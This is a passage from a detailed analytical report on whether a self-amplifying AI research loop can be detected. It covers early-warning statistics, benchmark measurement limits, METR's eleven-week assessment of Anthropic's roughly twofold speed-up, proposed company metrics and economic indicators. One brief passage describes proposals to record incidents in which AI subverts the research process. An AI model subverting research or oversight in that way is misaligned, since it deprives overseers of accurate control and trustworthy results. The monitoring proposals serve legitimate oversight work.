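observations, where 0.75 and 0.51 are 1 − ρ² in the two windows. A rise to only 0.6 would take about 860 per window. The 13 index records would make two windows of six, with which even a rise from 0.5 to 1 would not be statistically significant.

*Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) tested how well a method could recognise simulated series whose memory was growing. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.895 for series of 200 points to 0.957 for 500 and 0.972 for 1,000.

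The table shows how long it would take to fill two windows of 195.

| Series | New value | Values in the AI era | Time to collect 390 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index records | About every 53 days | 13 | 57 years |
| Time horizons | When METR measures a model | 26 | Decades |
| Productivity | Quarterly | About 15 | 98 years |
| Employment, some investment | Monthly | About 48 | 33 years |
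| Usage, code changes, experiments | Daily | Mostly private | 13 months |

Unevenly spaced observations are a lesser problem. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) introduces a method that rarely gives false alarms and copes with irregular sampling. But the method tracks how the variance changes with conditions, so it needs several observations under each set of conditions, which a series of single model releases does not provide.

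### Why daily data may not be enough

Daily data would not solve the problem, even though 195 days is less than seven months. An autocorrelation of 0.5 to 0.7 from one day to the next describes disturbances that fade in one and a half to three days, and a laboratory's lead fades much more slowly. For the slower laboratory in the previous section, the lead takes 2.6 years to fade when R_AI, the loop's reproduction number, is 0.5, and 14.6 years when it is 0.9. As R_AI rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the daily autocorrelation would rise only from 0.9989 to 0.9998.

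Measuring more often does not help, because each value then becomes almost a copy of the one before. When measurements are frequent, the sampling interval cancels out of the formulas that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give, and the standard error of an estimated recovery rate k depends only on k and the length of the window, W:

standard error of k ≈ √(2k/W)

With the same tolerance for error as before, telling a recovery rate k₁ from a slower one k₂ takes windows of length

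W = 2 × 6.18 × (k₁ + k₂)/(k₁ − k₂)²

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². For the fade times above, k₁ is 0.392 per year and k₂ is 0.0685, so each window must last about 54 years, whether the observer measures once a week or once a second. Proverbio and colleagues ran into the same limit with their simulated beehives.

A faster research cycle shortens the wait, but the delay limits how much. In the limit of very fast research, each pass multiplies a disturbance by R_AI, so the autocorrelation from one pass to the next is R_AI. By the formula for n, detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes 37 passes per window.

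| Research cycle | Fade time at R_AI = 0.5 | Fade time at R_AI = 0.9 | Length of each window |
|---|---|---|---|
| vσ = 1, delay of six months | 2.6 years | 14.6 years | 54 years |
| vσ = 5, delay of three months | 0.7 years | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| Fastest possible, delay of three months | 0.4 years | 2.4 years | 9 years |
| Fastest possible, delay of two weeks | 20 days | 4 months | 1.4 years |

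Only the last row is remotely practical, and it describes a laboratory that goes from an idea to a better AI researcher in two weeks, with the loop holding steady at each strength for more than a year. The numbers are rough because the formulas treat the loop as a simple bowl. The second window in the first row also covers fewer than four fade times, so the real requirement is probably longer. Burtsev also points out that existing evidence does not separately identify the strength of the loop, the share of gains that survives, or how fast research is getting harder. The fade times could be far off, but they would have to be off by a factor of about 50 for two years of data from the slower laboratory to give an answer.

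Because disturbances fade slowly, the trend also cannot be removed safely. A curve flexible enough to follow two years of AI progress would also fit a disturbance that lasts 15 years, so subtracting the curve would remove the disturbance too. A stiffer curve would leave in real changes of pace, which can set off false alarms just as growth curves do.

Daily records would show slower recovery in processes that change faster than the research loop. For example, if the number of people using a model took longer to return to normal after a disturbance, that might reflect a change in users' habits or the company's servers. That slowing would have as little to do with the research loop as hive temperature had to do with the number of bees.

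### Yardsticks that change, and run out

The set of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven new ones had just been added. Because the method estimates every model and benchmark together, adding a benchmark can change the scores of models released years ago.

METR's January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the estimates. After the task collection grew from 170 to 228, the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

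*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied another input, the time people need for each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. This is reassuring about the trend but not about early warning signals, which depend on measuring departures from the trend accurately.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a steady pace, its time horizon would rise quickly through the first range and then more slowly. Several models in a row would fall above or below the trend, which would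 raise autocorrelation even though the pace of improvement hadn't changed.

Benchmarks also measure progress poorly once scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for expected benchmark scores. It implies that a model at 165 on the index should get about 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and a model at 170 about 99%. Five points on the index, more than four months of progress at the recent pace, would therefore raise the score by only about one percentage point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same problem with time horizons. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) adds that errors in the human times probably inflate the estimates for the strongest models, and that correcting them might lower those estimates by about 30%. By November, *AI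 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

As measurement gets harder, the errors grow, and that alone can look like a warning signal. The 90% interval on the capability index is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. If independent errors grew in that proportion, their variance would rise about fivefold. But autocorrelation would fall, so requiring both variance and autocorrelation to rise would give some protection against a false warning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also mentions that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, making them look better than they are.

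### Release dates, secrecy and the missing control

Companies decide when to release a model, and a rival's announcement or a safety review can move the date by weeks. To make releases comparable, Epoch AI's researchers converted them to daily values, either carrying the last record forward or drawing a straight line to the next one. That is a sensible way to compare trends, but it would invalidate a test for slowing recovery. The 13 records become 636 daily values, which look like more than enough for the test but contain no more information than the original 13.

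The autocorrelation of the carried-forward series would mostly measure the gap between releases. If a new record came every 53 days, always by the same margin, the detrended daily series would be a sawtooth with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.89. If companies released half as often, the autocorrelation would rise to 0.94, a false alarm caused only by the change in release schedule.

The more useful records are private. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would suit this test because they preserve changes that are common across laboratories. But a new reporting system would have no earlier data for comparison.

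The AI case also has no control like Paul Lake. A control would have to be a leading laboratory that did not use AI in its research and learned nothing from laboratories that did.

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test, is the nearest substitute. It showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies have not trained models for the test's format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not show up in it.

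### Outages, new models and chip shortages

A known shock reveals the recovery rate without any assumption about noise, so accidents such as AI outages might substitute for decades of data. Most are too small, however. If AI tools failed and all progress stopped for a day, the capability index would lose about 0.04 points. A complete halt for a month would lower it by about 1.2 points, which is less than the typical measurement error. Programmers' output might drop sharply during an outage and recover the next morning, but that recovery would only show how quickly people get back to work.

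A breakthrough is large enough to show up in the data. When the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for them was already about 4.7 points above the line for older models. If their arrival had been an ordinary disturbance to a loop below its threshold, the gap should have shrunk, but by the end of February 2025 it had grown to 8.3 points. The growing gap is not evidence of self-amplification either, because the new methods changed how models improve, and companies were spending more computing power on them at the same time. Because conditions had changed, progress had no old course to return to.

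A shortage of chips is more promising, because it can slow one company sharply without changing its methods. Suppose a laboratory worked at half speed for three months and fell 1.75 points behind. A year later, using the slower laboratory's fade times, it would still be 1.2 points behind if R_AI was 0.5 and 1.6 points behind if it was 0.9. To tell these values apart with the usual error rates, an observer would need to average about 60 models with independent measurement errors, all from that laboratory, and know where it would have been without the shortage. Competitors' discoveries would also help it catch up, and management would probably rush to buy chips elsewhere.

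A planned interruption would be easier to interpret. A company could withhold AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a week and compare their output with that of the other teams. This would measure how much AI speeds up research now, which is a direct input to R_AI, but not how fast a lead fades.

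## What do direct measurements of AI research show?

Measuring the pace of research directly can take months, while measuring its recovery from disturbances would take decades. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by 14 points a year and the pace suddenly doubled, then after two new records, or about three and a half months, the score would be about 4 points above the old trend line, nearly four times its usual scatter around that line. In November 2026 METR reported a change of about that size at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. This is the best direct evidence so far of a research loop, but it does not show that the loop has become self-amplifying, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

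### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, computing power for training and staff use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared other material, including its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

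METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes this conclusion as the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

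The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. According to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace before and got a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

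### A steeper line or a single jump

The ratio depends on the analyst's choices, and METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

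One large jump in scores can also look like a faster pace. Suppose progress stayed at 15 points a year, but a larger model added 6 extra points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would rise by 24 points, which looks 1.6 times as fast, although the pace was the same before and after the jump. Anthropic did introduce a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways to test this. The data fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone. Unreleased models matter here too. According to Mowshowitz, adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

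It is less clear whether the faster pace extends to messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, while data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI implied about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

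Naam addresses the objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR measured a rate of improvement, so a short task length today does not contradict its result. But if progress on real research tasks lags behind progress on benchmarks, a doubling of benchmark progress would feed back into research less than it seems to.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

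METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and that AI contributed more to sustaining it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's guess, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

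The reasoning behind the 80% is mostly secret. METR lists evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

Bot Mutiny reports other reasons for caution that METR disclosed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

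Public figures offer a partial check. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving a personal opinion, asked how much more research that implies. In a standard economic model, if people spend a share β of their time coding, code output rises by a factor M, and nothing else improves, then research output rises by

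U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa got nearly the same answer after varying how easily code can substitute for other research work, because the ease of substitution and the implied coding speed-up have nearly offsetting effects on U. If code substitutes poorly, researchers shift their time to other tasks, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

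The estimate's weak point is that it relies on lines of code, and AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is bloated by a factor of 1.83, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and research output rises by a factor close to 2, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

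Randomised trials should give a cleaner answer, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (METR 2026). In a later trial, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Because of selection effects, METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, which it says could be much higher. Kwa adds that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that such a trial was no longer possible. This problem will grow as the tools become more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

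Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In the early-2025 study, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. In a METR survey published in May 2026, people reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work (METR, 2026). That month, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative response.

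METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them to use. In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

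If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below one half. If extra chips provided much of the speed-up, progress would slow when the company stopped buying them.

### Twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

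Whether METR's figures meet this test is debatable. The interval around the estimate of 1.9 extends well above and below 2, and the 1.7 attributed to AI is below 2. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain the doubling, and Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Statements from different months are also hard to compare, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to the policy.

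In April Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It concluded in its review that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

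In the first week of November, the same week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This came about a year too late to warn that AI was about to speed up research, since METR dates the faster pace to October 2025. The delay is partly due to the threshold itself, because overall progress rises much less than researchers' productivity. Kwa calculates that under the model with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, doubling overall progress through AI alone requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. If the company's computing power also grew eightfold over the two years this took, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution met the threshold.

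The threshold could still give early warning of self-amplification. In the simple model from the section on tipping points, a loop with R_AI below 1 eventually makes progress 1/(1 − R_AI) times as fast as it would be without AI. A doubled pace then corresponds to an R_AI of 0.5, still short of 1. But if R_AI had already jumped above 1, progress would pass through the same doubling. These cases can't be distinguished by pace alone, so meeting the threshold is a good reason to measure the strength of the loop directly.

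### Will the speed-up compound?

Cotra's case for rapid compounding starts with an estimate of how much AI must be helping researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, then algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

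Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, a two- to threefold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in effective research labour. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, though such reports have been unreliable before. If better models keep raising the figure, the feedback loop could run very quickly, which is Cotra's reasoning for superintelligence within a year.

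The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, also changed its view. Even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that 2027 will probably bring an AI research system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. One of their methods assumes that the recent rate of progress continues without further acceleration, and it still gives a date before the end of 2027. The failure of their earlier forecast is informative because they were looking for exactly this kind of acceleration.

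Others think a shortage of computing power could dampen the acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and a co-author, among others, for this view.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, helps to locate the disagreement by splitting the loop into three stages:

- Better models provide more research labour.
- More labour increases the total research effort.
- More effort produces better models.

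Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than expected. A doubling of pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views about the second stage, but a shortage could still come later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

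Tadepalli's objection weakens even the conclusion about the second stage. If Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments along with its AI labour, the doubling doesn't show that labour can speed up research without more computing power.

METR searched for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including human judgement about which ideas to pursue, data, and computing power for training, experiments or running AI researchers. METR's conclusion about bottlenecks matters more than its others for whether the speed-up will compound, but it is among the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

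### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues proposed metrics that would make such disputes easier to settle, and suggested who should collect each one. The table lists the metrics most relevant to the feedback loop, with the question each could help answer in the last column.

| Metric | Who could collect it | Question about the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies | Could AI do the work? |
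| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Companies | How much does AI add in practice? |
| Staff surveys | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | How much do researchers think AI adds? |
| Researchers' use of time | Companies, with software that outsiders build | Which tasks has AI taken over? |
| Number of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Is human effort growing? |
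| Distribution of computing power | Companies, governments in confidence, or outsiders | Could extra experiments explain the faster pace? |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Companies, or governments in confidence | Is AI replacing human labour? |

Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies track oversight by recording where they use AI for high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems have, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. Companies could also check past work to see how often human reviewers missed errors that AI introduced. This information matters for the feedback loop as well as for safety, because human review can slow the loop.

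No single metric is reliable on its own, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If companies relied more on AI for high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either trend alone. Similarly, faster progress is stronger evidence that AI is accelerating research if the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have grown no faster than before.

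These metrics mostly measure how far automation has gone and how it affects oversight. To tell whether the loop is self-amplifying, observers also need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for figures closer to this: how fast the efficiency of their algorithms is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

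### Experiments that would measure the gain

Cunningham and colleagues require a 15% gain in research productivity per index point for self-amplification. If Cotra's estimated tenfold gain in research labour had all arrived during the past year, when Anthropic's index was rising at about 29 points a year (the trend dprkay gives from METR's graph), the gain would be only about 8% per point.

This calculation is rough, because Anthropic's index is not on quite the same scale as the public one. The average for the year could also hide a rising trend. Lifland and colleagues argue that each point has recently added more to research productivity than the one before. If that continues, the loop could cross the threshold soon.

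A company could measure the gain per model generation with a randomised experiment. When a new model is ready, the company could give it to half of its research teams for a week and leave the others with the previous one. If the two models were 5 points apart on the index, the teams with the new model would be about 1.5 times as productive at 9% per point and twice as productive at 15%.

If the weekly output of similar teams typically differs by a factor of about 1.6, the experiment would need about 43 teams in each half to tell these two cases apart, with a 5% chance of one error and a 20% chance of the other. That is large, but a leading laboratory could probably run it, and nobody would have to work without AI.

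The hardest part would be judging output. Lines of code are a poor measure, so reviewers would need to assess the value of the results without knowing which model each team had used. A week is also too short to show whether the extra research leads to a better next model.

A company that withheld AI from random teams for a week, as the previous section suggested, could also give more computing power for experiments to random teams, both with and without AI. If AI helped only the teams with more computing power, that would support Tadepalli's explanation, and progress would probably stall without more chips. If AI helped equally with or without the extra computing power, compute would not yet be a serious bottleneck. But a week without AI could exaggerate its value, because researchers have reorganised their work around it and would need time to readjust.

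Measuring how quickly research gets harder requires keeping the researcher constant while the problem changes. A company can do this with an AI model but not with a human team, because it can keep an exact copy of the model. It could ask the model to improve last year's training method and then this year's, with the same computing power each time. Suppose the newer method is three times as efficient, and the model's percentage improvements to it are 60% as large as its improvements to the old one. Since 3 to the power −0.46 is about 0.6, each 1% gain in efficiency would slow further progress by about 0.46%. The feedback loop would amplify itself only if the same 1% gain also sped up research by more than 0.46% through better AI.

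The comparison would be fair only if the model's training data did not include the answers. A model trained on descriptions of this year's method could easily improve last year's, which would make research seem to be getting harder faster than it is.

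## What do economic indicators show?

A self-amplifying economic loop would eventually speed up growth, which would show up in the national accounts. By July 2026, US productivity growth had not departed from its recent levels, and the two statistics that gave the strongest signal had been rising since long before modern AI. This is only weak evidence against a loop that started recently, because changes inside AI laboratories can take years to affect these statistics.

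### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether growth is about to explode. The tests start from how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers.

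If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, machines' share of costs shrinks as they get cheaper, and the number of workers ends up limiting growth. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Machines then mostly make more machines, and because they also keep improving, the growth rate rises without limit.

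| Test | Why it would matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Below 1, workers remain a bottleneck | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | This is what an explosion would consist of | No |
| Rising capital share of income | Firms are spending more on machines and less on wages | Yes, slowly |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Computers and software should pile up | No |
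| Rising share of computers and software in all capital | These are the machines that improve fastest | Yes, slowly |
| Rising productivity in industries outside computing | Gains that statisticians miss in computing should surface in the industries that buy it | No |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and concluded that "the Singularity is not near." In a simulation, growth passed 20% a year, the paper's definition of a singularity, about when capital's share of income reached 80%. Capital's share of American income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in the share of computers and software put the singularity more than a century away.

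In the early stages, productivity is a better test than the capital share. In the simulation, labour is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. If capital starts with 40% of income and the number of machines grows by 3% a year, a rough calculation shows its share rising by about 0.6 points in the first year. That is close to the real trend, so a slowly rising share can't be used to distinguish the real economy from one that will explode in about 70 years. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that extra labour and machines don't explain. It would already be 4% a year in the simulated economy, compared with about 1% a year in the United States from 2000 to 2014.

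Capital's share of income is also hard to measure. Nordhaus points out that the figures for capital income include depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of self-employed people, and that some analysts attribute much of the share's increase to housing or measurement errors.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, formerly called the Takeoff Tracker, uses three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share, and the share of computers and software. The Lab left out the elasticity and the unmeasured gains because it has no timely, consistent estimates of them. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it expects that each machine would eventually produce more, which would lower the ratio, whereas Nordhaus predicted it would rise.

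| Indicator | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
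| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The June version of the page had seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong. By July, only the interest rate reading had changed, from neutral to mild. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports "no decisive evidence of transformation" on its overview page, which includes data from July 2026. According to the July page, the working paper that will explain the method in full is forthcoming.

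The network-adjusted capital share comes closest to measuring the loop. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose 40 cents of each dollar spent on a chip goes to the chip maker's investors, 20 cents to its staff and 40 cents to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' money also goes to investors, the network-adjusted share is 40 + 20, or 60%.

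At a capital share of 100%, nobody in the supply chain would be working for pay, so machines could reproduce themselves without people. At 60%, doubling the number of machines still requires a lot more labour. The Lab's measure for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century. A jump in the measure wouldn't necessarily indicate automation, since a chip maker could presumably also raise its capital share by raising its prices and profits.

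To rate each indicator, the Lab fits a straight line to the data, usually from 1997 up to 2019. It models the departures from the line as depending partly on the previous few departures, so good years tend to follow good years. It then generates many artificial histories from this model and refits the line to each, because two decades of data don't determine the line exactly.

The Lab uses each refitted model to simulate the years after 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. It then compares the real figure, averaged over a year, with the range of simulated figures. A real figure at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated range counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A figure at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

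### How often the tracker would give a false alarm

By construction, an indicator that has only fluctuated around its 2010 level has a 5% chance of giving a strong reading and a 20% chance of giving at least a mild one. With 12 such indicators, all independent, the chance of at least one strong reading is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. On average, 2.4 of the 12 would give a mild or strong reading.

The July page has six such readings, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent. They are correlated, however, because labour productivity feeds into output growth and two of the indicators depend on the stock of software. Correlation doesn't change the average of 2.4, but it makes the readings more likely to occur together. The table shows what happens if the indicators form groups that always move together.

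| How the 12 indicators behave | Chance of at least one strong reading | Chance of six or more mild or strong readings |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 46% | 2% |
| Six groups of two | 26% | 10% |
| Four groups of three | 19% | 18% |
| All move together | 5% | 20% |

When indicators are correlated, it is less common for at least one of them to give a strong reading, but when one does, several others are likely to as well. An observer who counted the six readings as six independent pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

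A larger problem is the assumption that trends stopped in 2010. The Lab made this assumption deliberately, so that a continuing trend would count as evidence. Suppose a series has risen every year since the 1990s by a tenth of the standard deviation of its fluctuations. By 2026 it would be 1.6 standard deviations above its 2010 level. It would be rated strong about 48% of the time and at least mild about 78% of the time, even though its trend had not changed.

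The two strong readings, the capital share and the share of software and research, are continuing their historical upward trends, according to the Lab's notes. These trends may well be part of a slow shift toward an automated economy, but they are not evidence that a new loop has started. To detect an onset, the tracker would have to extend each trend past 2019 and check whether the series had risen above it.

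Early warning signals are supposed to detect slower recovery from disturbances, but that slowing could itself trigger the tracker. If the correlation between one year's departure and the next rose from 0.8 to 0.9, fluctuations would become about 1.4 times as wide. A range based on the old correlation would then be too narrow, and an indicator with no trend would be rated strong about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

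### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices could react long before growth does, because they depend on what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

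r = d + θg

In the formula r = d + θg, r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, d measures how much people discount the future, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With d at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of extinction also raises rates, by raising d, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. A rise in rates could therefore be a warning of either rapid growth or extinction.

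Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, although the observations overlap heavily. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued that expectations of transformative AI would raise real rates, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were radically underestimating it.

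Real interest rates are a much weaker signal if investors think a growth explosion is possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will average 30% over the next ten years and a 90% chance that it will average 1%. A bond's price is an average over both cases, but the high-growth case adds little to it because extra money is worth very little to people who are already rich. If d, the rate at which investors discount the future, is 1%, the ten-year real rate is about 3%, only one percentage point higher than if they saw no chance of an explosion. If d is 0, the same beliefs give a rate of 2%. A 2% rate is therefore consistent with both impatient investors who expect ordinary growth and patient investors who see a 10% chance of an explosion.

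Actual rates have been in this ambiguous region. In May 2026, markets implied a real rate of about 2% for the five years starting in 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*.

Economists disagree about whether AI-driven growth would raise or lower interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' theory, rates can fall if AI makes the future more uncertain, because people save more as a precaution. With θ at 1, uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the rate by 2 points. Growth would not change rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, adds that if future goods are much better and cost no more, people may save more because a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now. Nordhaus's draft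 predicted that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's own equations, in which an extra machine produces more and more as machines improve.

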